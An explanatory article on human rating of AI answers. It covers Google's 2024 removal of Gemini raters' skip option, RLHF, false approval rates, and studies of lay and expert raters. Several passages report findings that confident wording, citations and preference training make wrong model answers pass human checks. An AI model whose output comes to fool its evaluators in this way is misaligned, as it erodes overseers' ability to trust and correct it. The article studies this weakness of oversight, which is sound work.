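# Human ratings of AI answers in specialised fields, and what happens when raters cannot verify them

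## How human ratings of AI answers are made, and the 2024 change in Google's instructions

To rate an AI answer, a person reads what a chatbot has written and gives it a score or a label, or chooses between two versions. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, collect large numbers of these ratings to evaluate and train their models. A *rater* is anyone who does this work, with or without a degree. A *specialist* is a rater with professional knowledge of the answer's field. Many of the answers concern medicine, law, science, mathematics or programming, and a rater may not know enough about the field to judge whether an answer is correct.

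### The instruction to stop skipping

In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported a change to the internal guidance for contractors who rated the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. They had previously been asked to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Google's new instructions, passed on by GlobalLogic, were "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they had no knowledge of the area.

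According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, contractors could now skip a task only if something was completely missing, such as the full prompt or the full response, or if it contained harmful content that they needed special consent forms to evaluate. They could no longer skip a task because they didn't know the subject. A contractor with no scientific background, who could previously have skipped a niche question about cardiology, now had to rate the answer to it.

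Google withdrew a *skip option*, a rule that lets raters pass on a task so that it can go to someone else. It asked instead for *partial ratings*, in which raters judge only the parts or qualities of an answer that they understand. A comment in which a rater admits to not knowing the field is called a *disclaimer note*. One contractor objected in internal correspondence that they had understood skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

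Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes a reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara. She said that raters do many kinds of work across many products, and that their feedback covers style and format as well as content. She added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but "when taken in aggregate" help Google measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would rate only what they understood.

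This explanation has some merit. A rater without medical training can still notice that a cardiology answer is in the wrong language or that its table is garbled, and skipping the whole task loses that information. Android Authority largely accepted the explanation for that reason but said the change still felt like a lowering of standards in order to process more data.

But the defence also depends on the rating form keeping the rater's view of the style separate from any verdict on the content, and on someone acting on the notes. Google's statement covers neither. Raters who judge only the parts they understand can also miss errors of omission. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion piece on how to judge such systems, describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline.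 One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. A rater who didn't know about the deadline could understand and approve every line of that answer.

Google also pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) it had released the same week. The benchmark tests whether an answer is accurate "with respect to given inputs", meaning the material supplied with the question. An answer can be faithful to a document that is out of date, and many medical questions come with no document. The benchmark is useful, but it doesn't replace review by the specialist who might have received the skipped task.

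Engadget's word "novices" is a bit unfair to the raters. GlobalLogic had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search business, and in 2023 it added "super raters" for Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. Many of them hold master's degrees or doctorates, according to PhoneArena. Eidelson's (2025) *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* cites a union complaint that puts the group GlobalLogic managed at around 1,800 people. The trouble is mostly that raters' expertise doesn't match their tasks, since a doctorate in history doesn't help with a question about a drug interaction, or a medical degree with one about contract law. This mismatch does not seem to be rare. In a survey of 160 US data workers, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's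 *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found that 87% regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training, though the survey comes from a union and an advocacy group, and the workers were describing their own training.

The practice continued after the news coverage. In 2025 The Guardian reported that raters with no special expertise were checking answers on architecture, astrophysics and medical guidance. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* relays the account of one rater who worked, under pressure to go faster, on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and looking up the text she was editing. Google responded much as it had before, but added that the ratings do not directly affect its "algorithms or models". These reports don't prove that the December 2024 wording is still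 in force. GlobalLogic's *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions* now advertises an "Expert Rater Service" with raters from particular fields, which is what the contractor was asking for. It is unclear from the advertisement whether Gemini's medical answers go through that service.

### From a prompt to a score

Suppose someone asks a model, "I take warfarin and I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take it. The model produces an answer, or the developer has two models produce one each. A work platform then assigns the prompt and the answer or answers to a rater. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin can send the task back if there is a skip option, but otherwise has to judge it.

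In an *absolute rating*, the rater judges one answer on its own, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a thumb up or down. In a *pairwise preference*, the rater chooses the better of two answers. Some work calls for both. Techzine, citing correspondence seen by TechCrunch, reported that contractors comparing Gemini's answers with those of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had up to 30 minutes per prompt to judge each answer on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness, and then decide which was better.

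With an absolute rating, a rater can in principle fail every answer. With a pairwise form, if both answers to the warfarin question recommend ibuprofen, the rater still has to pick one, and a dangerous answer wins. A form could offer "both are bad" as a third choice, but it would no longer be purely pairwise, and it would again depend on the rater recognising that both are bad. Pairwise forms are attractive to developers because people who would struggle to say whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may find it quite easy to say which of two answers they like better.

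Rating forms differ in what they store besides the verdict. Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Gemini models, collects both thumbs ratings and side-by-side votes. Google says it records the conversation history, prompts, responses, uploaded files, parameter settings, feedback and usage details for the site's Playground section. That list does not include the voter's profession. These voters are users rather than hired fact-checkers, but the example shows how much technical context a developer can keep about a vote without learning whether the voter knew the subject.

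A developer then combines many ratings into an *aggregate score*, such as an approval rate, a mean or a rank. AI researchers usually collect three to five ratings for each test example and treat the majority's verdict as correct, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. The study, by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated raters based on five real datasets and tried thousands of ways to split a rating budget. One to five raters per example were often too few to compare two models reproducibly, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. Where only the majority verdict matters, using a few raters on many examples works better. The five datasets cover toxic language, the safety of chatbot replies and what different cultures find offensive, all questions on which reasonable people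 differ. Questions about warfarin are different, because ten more raters who have never heard of the drug would only add ten more guesses, quite possibly all the same.

Some developers replace human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates the answers of other models. GPT-4, a model from 2023, rated the answers in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two collections of preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preferences, acknowledges that GPT-4's ratings were better than low-quality human ones. It also argues that GPT-4 favours its own answers and that data rated by a model can be no more accurate than that model. GPT-4's accuracy was 86.0% on RewardBench, a test for models that judge answers. That figure is now out of date, but the concern about a limit on accuracy applies to any judge, including a human.

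### Ratings that measure and ratings that train

Developers use ratings to measure a model or to train it, and most of Google's defence rests on this distinction. A mistaken rating used for measurement makes a reported figure wrong but doesn't change the model, while in training the mistake becomes part of what the model learns to do.

The usual method of training on ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People first compare or score answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The July 2024 version of Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes this procedure for Gemini, with a reward model that learns "what people prefer" from responses that people have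 rated against one another. Google writes that experts typically write or review the example answers that Gemini imitates at an earlier stage of training, but it does not say this about the preference data.

Companies can use a simpler variant to adapt Gemini to their own users. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* explains that they can collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, pairwise choices or scores. Each training example then consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the model learns to make the preferred kind of response more likely and the dispreferred kind less likely. The example records which response was preferred, but not whether either is true. That is fine for matters of taste, and Google Cloud presents the method as a way to learn "subjective user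 preferences".

It is unclear whether the GlobalLogic ratings were used to evaluate Gemini or to train it. In the July overview, Google writes that feedback from evaluators, who assess the quality of responses and suggest improvements, "becomes part of the Gemini learning process". According to the December statement, raters' work does not directly affect the algorithms. Both may be true if the evaluators in the overview are not GlobalLogic's contractors. Both may also be true if the ratings were used in RLHF, where a rating affects the chatbot only through the reward model. The December statement would then be accurate but not reassuring, because the ratings would still help train Gemini. Some reports hint that the contractors did more than evaluate. The union's complaint, as Eidelson reports it, has them "doing rating, labeling and training", and PhoneArena describes super raters who also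 rewrite responses.

Outsiders cannot settle the point from what Google publishes. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of its scoring of AI developers on disclosure, gives Google zero both for naming its sources of new human-made data and for disclosing the instructions given to the workers who produce it. In the report, Google confirms that the data for the later stages of training included human preferences, and cites safety and security as its reasons for withholding the sources.

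The two uses also overlap. Suppose a developer builds two versions of a model, has raters score both, and releases the one with the higher average. The raters have decided which model the public gets, even though their ratings were not used in training. If they preferred the version that was more often wrong about warfarin, the public will get more wrong answers about that drug.

### Gold labels and false approvals

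Judging whether a rating is mistaken requires a *gold label*, the verdict that an evaluation treats as true. It may come from a known answer, from a test that a computer can run (as with program code), or from careful specialist work without a time limit. A majority vote doesn't qualify just because the raters agree. The Hindustan Times piece notes that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree very consistently and all be wrong. It also cites an analysis of 284 papers on the evaluation of long AI-written texts, more than half of which did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another.

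Back to the headache. Answer A advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. Answer B replies that ibuprofen is a common remedy for headaches, gives the usual dose and recommends taking it with food. All of that would be sound advice for most adults, which is why B reads so well, and for this patient it is unsafe. The gold label for A is "acceptable" and for B "unacceptable". Now two ratings come in:

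| Prompt | Answer | Rater | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2081 | A | 17 | 4 |
| 2081 | B | 52 | 4 |

Rater 17, a cardiologist, knew the interaction and found the advice right, but took off a point because the answer doesn't mention the warning signs of bleeding. Rater 52, who has no medical training, recognised the dose from the packet in his kitchen and liked the tip about food, but took off a point because the tone was a little curt. Both gave the answer a 4, and the developer's average counts the two scores equally. Rater 52 may well have added a disclaimer in the comment field, but the average doesn't take comments into account.

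Another column for the rater's profession would help if its contents were true and the named person did the judging. The second condition can fail too. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that several of them lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

If a score of 4 counts as approval, Rater 52 has produced a *false approval*, a wrong or unsafe answer that a rater marks as acceptable. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong answers that raters mark as acceptable (research papers usually call it the false positive rate). If 50 out of 200 answers are wrong and raters approve 20 of those 50, the rate is 40%. Leaving out the 150 correct answers makes the rate informative, but it also means the rate can't be computed from ratings alone, because one has to know which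 50 answers were wrong. A developer with a million ratings and no gold labels can calculate a precise approval rate but not the false approval rate.

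## What raters go by when they cannot check an answer

Rater 52 approved a dangerous answer about warfarin because it read like a good answer. To find the mistake, he would have had to suspect that the warfarin mattered, look up whether ibuprofen interacts with it, and understand the result well enough to trust it over the answer. That takes time and some prior knowledge, since people rarely look up an interaction they don't know might exist. He could see at a glance that the answer was fluent, sounded confident and had a sensible length, so he judged those things instead and inferred that the medical advice was also correct.

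A rater can judge an answer by its *surface cues* instead of its accuracy without being lazy, and probably without noticing. Surface cues are properties that a reader can see without knowing the field, such as fluency, confident wording, length, structure and citations. Noticing them takes almost no effort, while checking a single claim can take longer than reading the whole answer. Pay adds to the pressure to rely on them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers 60 pence to check a pair of chatbot answers for a list of errors, and asked them to look up the facts on Wikipedia or Google. The median payment across their experiments was over £13 an hour, which at 60 pence a pair leaves less than three minutes for both answers.

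Giving raters more time may not help if they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, and the time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099), though this could be because harder claims take longer. Participants who were shown evidence or a model's explanation were also fairly confident when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

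### Hidden instructions and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues studied what a single quality score captures. They collected answers from four 2023 language models to everyday requests to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something, and added the reference texts that came with the requests. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 of these texts for ten types of error, while a separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much the overall score fell when each type of error was present.

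Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misstating something from the request. At least some crowdworkers had noticed these errors, so their small effect on scores isn't only due to errors that nobody saw. Missed errors may still partly explain it, because the people who gave the scores were not the people who had looked for errors. When the people who had looked for errors also gave overall scores, their scores followed the errors more closely.

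The researchers also paired some requests with answers that the same model had written to different requests. This made the answers irrelevant but did not change whether their facts were true. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy "regardless of what the request said", but raters still marked more factual errors and internal contradictions in the mismatched answers.

The raters were paying attention, since they rated the mismatched answer below the one next to it more than 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer, which then affects every rating they give it on the form. That is plausible, although some raters may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong answer to this question". In either case, the ratings for factual errors also reflected other things.

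In a second experiment, the researchers varied the style of the answers by starting each request to the model with an instruction that the raters never saw. One instruction asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", and another for a cautious, uncertain one. These two instructions change the answer's *assertiveness*, meaning how confidently it is worded, whether or not it is correct. Two others asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for complex, technical language. Five models produced a total of 1,500 answers. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves as a reference.

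This is how many answers contained a factual error according to each group, leaving out answers in which the model refused:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious, uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative, persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the authors in every style. In the cautious answers their rate was more than half the authors' rate, and in the assertive answers it was less than a tenth. The two columns also move in opposite directions. Compared with no instruction, the assertive one raised the authors' count and halved the crowdworkers' count, while the cautious one did the reverse. Anyone who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that telling a model to sound like an authority makes it more accurate. (The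 cautious answers probably had fewer real errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.)

The expert judgments used as the reference are the weak part of this study. The "experts" were the paper's three authors, who knew their own hypothesis and could not avoid noticing how confident each answer sounded. They were careful readers of everyday texts rather than specialists, so their verdicts are not quite gold labels. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five styles, each figure in the right-hand column rests on about 60 answers, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three of them. That rise may well be noise, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to explain that way.

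Overall scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), and raters liked longer answers until the text began to repeat itself. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness raises scores, because a good answer may also strike people as more assertive. Part of the correlation with assertiveness may come from refusals, which the cautious instruction made far more common (24% of answers, against 3.5% without it).

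### Wrong proofs that passed as correct

Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, studied people who had more knowledge than the crowdworkers and no three-minute limit. They built CheckMate, a platform on which a person chats with a model and then rates each of its replies. Volunteers, from undergraduates to professors of mathematics, worked on undergraduate-level theorems with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which model they were using. Before each problem, they rated from 0 to 6 how confident they were of solving it alone.

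Some participants who rated themselves 3 or lower gave wrong replies the top mark, "completely correct". William Hart, a number theorist and co-author, commented on several of these replies, including two that a mathematician who knows the topic can refute in a sentence. One gave the degree of a polynomial as n when it was clearly n + 1. The other wrongly stated that a certain matrix had to equal its own transpose (its mirror image across the diagonal).

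In his own sessions with GPT-4, Hart found an error that is easier to miss. The task was to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in whole numbers when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 correctly reasoned that a must be odd, wrote it as 2k + 1, and expanded aⁿ into 1 + 2kn + 4s. It then set this expansion equal to 2ᵐ, dropping the 1 that the original equation adds to aⁿ. Hart calls the step "beguiling" and thinks that a human might overlook it. Everything before it is correct, the notation is right and the strategy is sensible, so a reader who goes by these things has no reason to doubt the step.

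Participants later described how they had coped. One was often "too lazy to check the model's lengthy response". Another compared the work to marking homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything is wrong, but hard when valid arguments surround a mistake. Another way of coping was to ask the model the same question from a different angle, which tests whether its answers are consistent but not whether they are right.

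The study shows that these false approvals happen among people with mathematical training, but it gives no rate for the unsure participants, and its sample was small, with 25 entries and 261 rated interactions. Ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.83. This offers little reassurance because the same person gave both ratings, and a participant who is fooled by a wrong proof will probably also find it helpful.

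### Wording, length and citations in later experiments

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested wording and length separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their 301 participants, most without specialist knowledge, read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were trivia, and others came from exams between high-school and professional level. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old by now.

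The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their measure was how often a participant would give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give 50%. The figure was 59% to 60% for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, and 75% to 78% for the probabilities that the models computed internally, which users don't normally see.

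In the next experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and were either long, short or a bare statement of about nine words. Participants believed the confident versions much more than the doubtful ones. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, although length did not help them judge correctness. They told right from wrong 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement. On the exam questions, they then chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. They did no better by overruling it, as they were right in 33% of those cases and the model was right in 39%.

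In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people trusted a commercial chatbot's answers more when they had citations, even when the researchers had attached the citations at random. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Citations should be a better cue, since a reader can follow them. Participants who checked them trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been the ones who checked.

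Votes on public comparison sites show the same pattern, with one exception. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' choices between models that search the web. Its statistical model gives each feature of an answer a coefficient, which is higher the more strongly the feature is associated with winning votes. Irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient (0.27) as citations that supported the claim next to them (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

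The exception is *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers based on the scientific literature. Its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.141, against 0.33 in *Search Arena*. The influence of surface cues evidently depends on who is voting and what they are voting on. People who come to a site for scientific questions may know the literature better, or may just be more willing to open a reference.

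Style doesn't always have a measurable effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy; the dataset mattered more. But a persuasive style could still raise people's confidence uniformly without changing that match.

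If raters judge by appearance because they can't check an answer, they should do better when they can. A study of political claims, *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021), fits this. Crowdworkers judged 180 public statements that professional fact-checkers had already judged. They had a search engine and had to give the address of a web page that supported each verdict. Their judgements agreed well with the professionals'. Hosking and colleagues had also told their raters to look things up, but did not make them show what they had found. The subject matters too. A web page often settles whether a politician quoted a tax figure correctly, and an untrained reader can understand it, but a page about a drug interaction is harder to apply to a particular patient.

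### What raters expect of the model

A rater may also know, or think they know, which model wrote the answer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. For many participants, the page at the start introduced the wrong model, so someone working with GPT-3.5 might read that they had GPT-5, or the other way round. Participants then used the model to help them recreate an image, write a message to a potential employer, and invent funny acronyms.

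Participants who believed their model was better than it was rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average before using it, while those who believed it was worse than it was gave it 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the advertised model had no significant effect on it.

Participants' results on the tasks hardly predicted changes in their opinion, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two rating scales, neither significant. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted these changes far better (0.47 and 0.50), as did a gain in confidence in their own ability to do the tasks (0.47 and 0.36).

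These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Raters who say a model beat their expectations are nearly saying that they think better of it, though the paper maintains that the two measures are distinct. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, as did the human raters' scores with each other. Scores that noisy can hide a real connection between performance and opinion, although they were good enough to tell stronger models from weaker ones. The tasks were also creative and the ratings concerned a whole model, so the results are only weak evidence about how people rate a single answer about chemotherapy. The effect of a model's name does carry over. A rater who believes that an answer comes from the best model on the market starts with a higher opinion of it, and may be unable to correct that opinion if they can't check the content.

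### When good style is good evidence

A rater who knows nothing about warfarin has to go by something, and there is some reason to go by appearance. Among human writers, people who have mastered a subject tend to write about it more clearly than people who haven't, so a reader who trusts the clearer text will often be right.

How well raters can judge answers by their polish depends on how often wrong answers are as polished as correct ones. Suppose that 150 of 200 answers are correct, and that 135 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones are polished. A rater who approves only the polished answers approves 155, of which 87% are correct, compared with 75% if the rater approved everything. But the rater still approves 20 of the 50 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 40%.

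Suppose the developer then improves only the writing, so that 45 of the 50 wrong answers are polished too. Polish now appears in 90% of both the correct and the wrong answers, so the rater can no longer use it to tell them apart. Working as before, the same rater approves 180 answers. Only 75% of these are correct, no better than a random pick, and the false approval rate has risen to 90%.

A language model can easily write well about a subject without having reliable information about it. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a single hidden sentence was enough to change the tone of the answers. Complex language might have helped the crowdworkers judge accuracy, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in answers that used it than in answers in simple language (18.6% against 25.0%, on small numbers). But the crowdworkers' own error counts barely differed between the two, and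 followed assertiveness, a misleading cue, much more closely.

Developers could in principle make the wording of explanations match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appears when that confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In those judgements, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate.

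Evidence from newer models is less encouraging. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning helps a reader see that its answer is wrong. They compared small models with larger ones, such as Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, on mathematics and factual questions. The larger models were right more often, but when they were wrong, their reasoning did less to reveal the error. The same happened within one small model, Tulu 3.1, as its training went on. Some of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems had looked right without any reasoning. After reading the reasoning, raters caught 72% of such answers at an earlier stage of training, but only 60% after the model was trained on preferences. The researchers suggest that this training polishes all of the model's output, including the reasoning behind wrong answers.

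Most of the raters here were language models standing in for people, a serious limitation. The researchers compared the models' judgments with those of 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test and found moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. This small difference doesn't suggest that the reasoning helped them.

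Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve the cues. They had models rewrite the reasoning in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language, but none of these reliably helped raters catch errors. Adding wording that expressed doubt where a model was least confident helped little, because the models were often confident even when they were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues may have had better results with this partly because they deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. On factual questions, raters' verdicts improved when a stronger model checked each claim in the explanation and flagged the doubtful ones in the text. This held for all three models tested, on both sets of questions.

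## How ratings differ between lay people, trainees and specialists

Specialists should need surface cues less, since they can compare an answer with what they already know. Researchers can test whether specialists do better by giving the same answers to people with different amounts of training. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, using questions sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, where physicians and pharmacists advise other doctors on medicines. The researchers took 70 consecutive questions from 2023, nearly all about particular patients, and had ChatGPT answer them as well. Three doctors then read each question with both answers, unlabelled and in random order, and noted whether they found any factual errors.

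| Evaluator | Professional experience | Errors found in chatbot's answers | Errors found in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Advanced | 4 years | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Expert | 23 years | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |

The expert, a specialist in clinical pharmacology, reported the most errors in both columns. But the doctor with four years' experience reported errors in nine fewer chatbot answers than the doctor with one year, so error detection did not rise steadily with training.

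Each level had only one evaluator, so the dip may have nothing to do with level of training. The "beginner" was a resident in internal medicine and clinical toxicology, and the "advanced" evaluator was a resident in internal medicine, so the beginner may have known more about how drugs affect people.

The study also has no gold labels. It counts the errors each doctor reported, and a doctor who reports more may be more knowledgeable or just stricter. If all 39 chatbot answers that the expert flagged were wrong, the advanced evaluator, who flagged 23, missed at least 16 of them, a false approval rate of at least 41%. The beginner missed at least 7 of the 39, or 18%. Each rate would be higher if that doctor flagged any answers that the expert did not.

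Some of the expert's lead probably comes from omissions, which are hard to notice without knowing the field. In their comments, the evaluators sometimes counted missing information as an error, and the most serious faults in the physicians' answers were omissions. One answer did not mention that aspirin and tinzaparin, which both hinder clotting, raise the risk of bleeding when taken together. The chatbot's worst errors were cruder, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

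The three doctors agreed much more closely on which answer they preferred, choosing the physicians' answer 69, 68 and 70 times out of 70. This agreement is less impressive because they also correctly identified the chatbot's answer in 209 of 210 cases, and all three co-authored the paper. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the study is now more useful as evidence about raters than about chatbots.

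### Agreement and accuracy

Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure how much more often raters agree than they would by chance, given how common each label is. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a similar measure for scores on a scale. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means roughly the agreement that chance would produce.

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, labelled political texts for 14 concepts. For one concept, pairs of them agreed on 90% of labels on average, but alpha was only 0.372. Few texts fit the concept, so people who answered "no" almost every time would have agreed nearly as often. Errors in a good model's answers are also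 rare, so raters looking for them can also reach a high percentage of agreement by chance.

In the Hannover study, alpha was 0.943 for which answer was better, but 0.486 for whether an answer contained an error, which the researchers call insufficient. For the quality of the language, it was slightly negative (−0.160). The definition of language quality included the correct use of medical terms, so judging it took more than general language skill. The expert gave the chatbot's language a median of 3 out of 5, and the advanced evaluator gave it a 5.

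None of these statistics involves a gold label, and kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for mistakes that raters share. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and that 12 of those 20 are well written. Two raters who judge by the writing both approve the 80 correct answers and the 12 well-written wrong ones, and both reject the other 8. Their kappa is 1, but their false approval rate is 60%. Now suppose that two specialists each approve two wrong answers and reject four correct ones, with no mistakes in common. They agree on 88 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.65, and each has a false approval rate of 10%.

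### Lay ratings of medical answers and emotional support

Some specialists expect lay people to miss errors in AI answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts examined a model's answers to scholarly questions. All ten reported incorrect answers of some kind, and five worried about plausible but false statements that would mislead a non-expert.

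Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this on the public. They collected 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these judgments to sort 56% of the answers into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. They then ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten questions with one answer each, drawn from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

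In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
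| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Lay people rated the low-accuracy answers slightly above the doctors' answers in every column, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The low-accuracy group did not consist only of wrong answers, so the 87% is not a false approval rate. Three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group, even if no physician had called it wrong. Some answers may also have been placed there because the physicians knew an AI had written them. In a follow-up, physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors' answers, whereas physicians who did know rated the AI's answers lower. Different people took part in the two conditions, however, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.

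The doctors' answers were also badly written. The examples in the paper have typing errors and clipped, confusing sentences, and participants said they understood the doctors' answers less well than the low-accuracy AI answers (3.97 against 4.48 out of 5). They may have rated the doctors' answers lower because of the writing. Even so, they gave the low-accuracy answers high absolute ratings and said they would probably follow the advice.

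Newer models make fewer crude errors, and some of the remaining problems are harder for lay people to see. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It distinguished between soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, but if someone writes that a friend ignored a message out of spite, a warm reply that agrees may strengthen a mistaken belief.

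Two people from a university's professional counselling programme coded 60 of the replies, using a detailed scheme that asked whether each behaviour was present and how strong it was. A group of 94 lay adults used a simplified version of the scheme on a set of 90 replies that included those 60, with about three lay ratings per reply. The researchers measured agreement as follows:

| Agreement between | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
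|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| The lay average and the trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The figures for individual lay raters are ICCs and the others are weighted kappas, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But lay raters clearly agreed with one another much less than the trained raters did, and they hardly agreed at all on endorsement. Averaging the lay ratings helped by cancelling some of the individual noise. The lay average for endorsement matched the trained average about as well as the trained raters matched each other, though the figure for the trained raters is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

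Chi and colleagues also looked at the cases where both trained raters had marked endorsement as present. In 18 of these 30 cases (60%), most of the lay raters who rated the same reply also recognised it. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters seldom saw endorsement where both trained raters had seen none (14% of cases), so they were not marking the form at random. They missed endorsement even though the form described it and asked them to look for it.

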